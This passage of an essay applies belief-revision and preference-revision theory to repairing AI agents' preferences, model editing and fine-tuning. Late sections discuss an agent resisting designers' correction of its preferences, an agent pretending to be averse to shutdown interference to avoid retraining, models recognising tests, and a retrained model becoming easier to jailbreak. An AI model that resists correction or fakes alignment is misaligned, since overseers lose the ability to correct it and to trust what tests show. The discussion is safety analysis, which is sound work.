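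Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, give the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. This person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They can't keep all three old beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which one to drop. In AGM, revising a set of beliefs K to include a new belief p takes two steps:

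K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The agent removes enough beliefs that K no longer implies the opposite of p, and then adds p and everything that follows from it.

The agent can choose what to remove by ranking its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature would usually rank above a single observation because it explains more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), just losing as little as possible has implausible consequences. AGM therefore allows a more cautious method, in which the agent finds the largest sets of old beliefs that are consistent with the new one, selects the best of these sets, and keeps only the beliefs they share. A similar method would be too cautious for the file assistant. The three rankings that reverse a single preference have no comparison in common, so the assistant would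 have no preferences left among its options.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2022) apply the theory to preferences. In their example, a streaming service ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, and then learns that the user prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. It can move the comedy to the top, which keeps the arthouse film above the biopic, or move the arthouse film to the bottom, which keeps the biopic above the comedy. Haret and Wallner show that the two new rankings tie under any measure of distance that meets a few mild conditions.

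Haret and Wallner rank the old comparisons by how strongly the user holds them. The service starts with the new preference and any old ones that can't form a cycle with it. It then adds the rest from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle. They prove that every revision method satisfying four basic principles is equivalent to this procedure with some ranking of the old comparisons.

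The procedure can do harm if the new preference is the bad one. Suppose the file assistant originally ranked asking first, logging next and silence last. Complaints about interruptions then taught it to prefer silence to asking. If it holds its preference for asking over logging more strongly than its preference for logging over silence, the procedure gives

S ≻ A ≻ L,

and the assistant deletes silently. The new preference always survives, so no ranking of the old ones could have kept asking on top.

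The office notices and teaches the assistant to prefer asking to silence. Applying the procedure again gives

A ≻ S ≻ L.

The assistant again asks before deleting, but when the owner is away it now deletes without keeping a log. Each revision changed as few comparisons as possible, but together they reversed its preference for keeping a log, which nobody had wanted to change.

The office could have prevented this by deciding in advance which preferences should change last. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) describes a model by Sven Ove Hansson that includes a set of such preferences. If the preference for logging over silence had been in that set, the first revision would have produced L ≻ S ≻ A, and the assistant would have logged its deletions. The office could also have used a method that, unlike AGM, allows an agent to reject a new attitude.

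Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revision takes effort. An old preference may preserve the result of reasoning the agent has since forgotten. Stable preferences also support a person's identity and long-term plans.

The ranking is hard to obtain. Almeida and Casals note that AGM gives little guidance on how to derive one from users, data or experts, and that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The standard rules for entrenchment also imply that the ranking is complete. So a developer who applied them to an agent with preferential gaps would need a complete ranking of what the agent should give up, even if its other preferences were incomplete.

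### Leaving the preferences alone

The Caprice Rule, resolute choice and Dynamic Strong Maximality change how an agent chooses over a series of trades without changing its preferences. The proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rely on the condition that no cycle contains a strict preference. The same condition determines whether someone could make the agent's preferences complete and transitive without reversing any of them. An agent with incomplete preferences but no cycles can therefore avoid bad trades and keep its preferences as they are, while the file assistant can't satisfy transitivity without losing a preference.

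Another proposal is to describe an agent with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers X to Y only if every function in the set ranks X higher, so a disagreement between functions represents a gap. Tan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. Under one natural rule for intervals, the agent prefers X to Y only if X's whole interval lies above Y's. The ice cream customer fits this rule if mint runs from 4 to 5, mint with chips from 6 to 7, and pistachio from 3 to 8.

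The warehouse program doesn't fit. Suppose it prefers 100 orders to 99 on a long night and 50 to 40 on a short night, but has no preference between long and short nights. The intervals would have to satisfy

bottom of 100 ≤ top of 40 < bottom of 50 ≤ top of 99 < bottom of 100,

which is impossible because the chain ends where it began. Two utility functions can represent these preferences easily if the program never packs 1,000 orders in a night. Both count the orders packed, but one adds 1,000 points to every long night and the other adds 1,000 to every short night. A developer who rewrote the program with intervals would have to change its preferences, perhaps without realising it.

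An agent with a set of utility functions still has to act when those functions rank its options differently. Dietrich and colleagues discuss a related problem, Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two identical bales of hay. If the ass has one rule for deciding to go left and another for deciding to go right, it may form both intentions, and in their model reasoning can't remove either intention. A program can avoid this by picking an option at random, but the random choice is then part of its conduct and needs testing too.

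None of this prevents someone from filling the gaps later. Thornley tentatively suggests training the agent to value its present pattern of preferences as an end in itself, but the agent might then protect its faults too. Suppose the paperclip agent values keeping this pattern as much as 20 clips, however long it lives. It would refuse an offer of 6 clips to let someone fill its gap, but it would also give up as many as 19 clips to stop its designers from correcting a mistaken preference.

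| Proposal | What it changes | What it preserves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | Some preferences | As many other preferences as possible | A ranking of what to give up last |
| A new decision rule | Choices over a series of trades | All preferences, including gaps | No cycles, and a record of past options or a plan |
| A set of utility functions | The description of the preferences | Gaps | No cycles, and a way to act when the functions disagree |
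| Valuing present preferences | The agent's goals | The whole pattern of preferences | A pattern worth keeping |

Of these proposals, only minimal change can remove a preference cycle. For an agent whose only fault is a gap in its preferences, a new decision rule seems safest, because it deals with bad trades without giving the agent a new preference or a reason to resist correction.

### Editing and retraining language models

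Developers rarely have a list of a language model's preferences that they can rearrange. They have to change its weights, which may affect many answers at once. Model editing is meant to limit this by changing the weights so that the model gives a new output for a specific input. As *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) explains, most of this work concerns single facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Massaguassú is in Brazil". Because the goal is to add the fact while keeping the model's knowledge logically consistent, model editing faces the same difficulties as belief revision.

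Requiring every other answer to stay the same can make the edited model inconsistent. For example, it might say that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, Brazil, and that they are compatriots. The protected set therefore has to leave out any answers that ought to change with the new fact, and someone has to work out which ones those are.

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, whereas a language model gives different answers with different probabilities. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* therefore uses Bayesian reasoning as its standard, though it notes that the right Bayesian revision isn't always straightforward either. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to its belief about John's birthplace, 90% to its belief about Pedro's and 80% to the claim that they are compatriots, and treats the three as independent. It then learns only that they can't all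 be true. Bayes' rule lowers the probabilities to about 97%, 65% and 30%. The model doesn't have to drop any belief completely, and the one it held least firmly changes most.

Fine-tuning can include a similar condition, usually as a penalty for departing from the original model. Han and colleagues used a related method, in which a frozen copy of the original model rates the new model's answers. This reduced sycophancy while largely avoiding losses of ability.

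A penalty that averages over many prompts can still miss a serious change. Suppose the file assistant asks first 99% of the time on each of 1,000 protected prompts. One kind of retraining lowers this to 98% on every prompt. Another leaves it at 99% on 999 prompts but lowers it to 1% on the last. The average KL distance from the original is about 0.0039 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second. If the last prompt concerns the only copy of the company's accounts, the second change would matter far more to the office, even though the two averages are close. The developer could set a separate limit for each prompt, but would have to know which prompts to include.

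### Difficulties with protected conduct

Small changes to an agent's preferences can change its conduct a lot. Suppose an assistant scores asking before it deletes at 5 and deleting silently at 4.9, so it always asks. If a repair raises the score for deleting silently to 5.1, the assistant never asks when it has that option. If a repair lowers that score to 1, the assistant's choices between the two stay the same. One measure that Grüne-Yanoff considers counts how many options have new scores, so it rates the two repairs as equally large. Another adds up how far the scores have moved, relative to their average, so it rates the harmful repair as much smaller. Neither measure shows which repair changes what the assistant does, so the developer has to check its choices directly.

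People may also disagree about what to protect. In the office, folder owners might protect the choice of asking over logging, auditors might protect logging over silence, and busy staff might protect silence over asking. Each request is reasonable and any two are compatible, but all three together recreate the cycle. Tan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows. Negotiating is fairer than leaving the decision to the engineer, but at least one group would still have to give up its request.

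Even describing the protected conduct can require judgement. Thornley points out that an agent is resisting shutdown if it manipulates the user to avoid being shut down, but not if it avoids shutdown by satisfying the user. To apply that distinction, a developer has to decide what counts as manipulation. People can also leave something important out of the description because nobody expects it to change. For example, when Gautam and colleagues trained a model to stay calm under repeated criticism, it became much easier to jailbreak.

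A repair that preserves good conduct in tests may not preserve it elsewhere. Thornley warns that training an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button may make it averse only to the methods of interference that came up in training. An agent that understood its situation might also pretend to be averse to avoid being retrained.

A developer could check a repair by using the shutdown tests that Biyani and colleagues built from recordings of agents at work, with the same recordings before and after the repair. Biyani and colleagues also studied how easily models could recognise the tests as tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Changes in the situation can also matter a great deal. For example, Claude Fable 5 became far less likely to comply once it couldn't check whether a request was genuine.

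A repaired agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses, even if the tests were a fair sample of those uses.

Rules that preserve an agent's beliefs can also preserve its mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source later says that she did have a child. Under an AGM rule called Recovery, which aims to prevent unnecessary losses, the reader then regains both original beliefs, although their only source was the novel. A well-known alternative avoids this but can make unrelated beliefs depend on each other. For example, a scholar who gives up a belief about where her car is might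 also have to give up her belief that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, or the other way round.

Grüne-Yanoff's principle of conservatism makes an exception for a preference that the agent has good enough reasons to drop. Someone has to assess those reasons to apply the exception, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the fault.

The weeding machine shows what a protected set can achieve and what it can't. Suppose an engineer repairs the machine's follow-through only on patches with knotweed, leaving its treatment of orchid patches as it was. Each week it now finishes all six knotweed patches it starts and, on average, 0.8 of an orchid patch, so its value to the reserve is

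6 − 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

This is far better than the −1.2 before the repair or the −6 after a complete one. But the machine still reverses its preferences on orchid patches and destroys as many orchids as before. To choose this repair, the engineer also has to know that the orchids are worth protecting, and that knowledge would be enough to show that the machine's goal is wrong.
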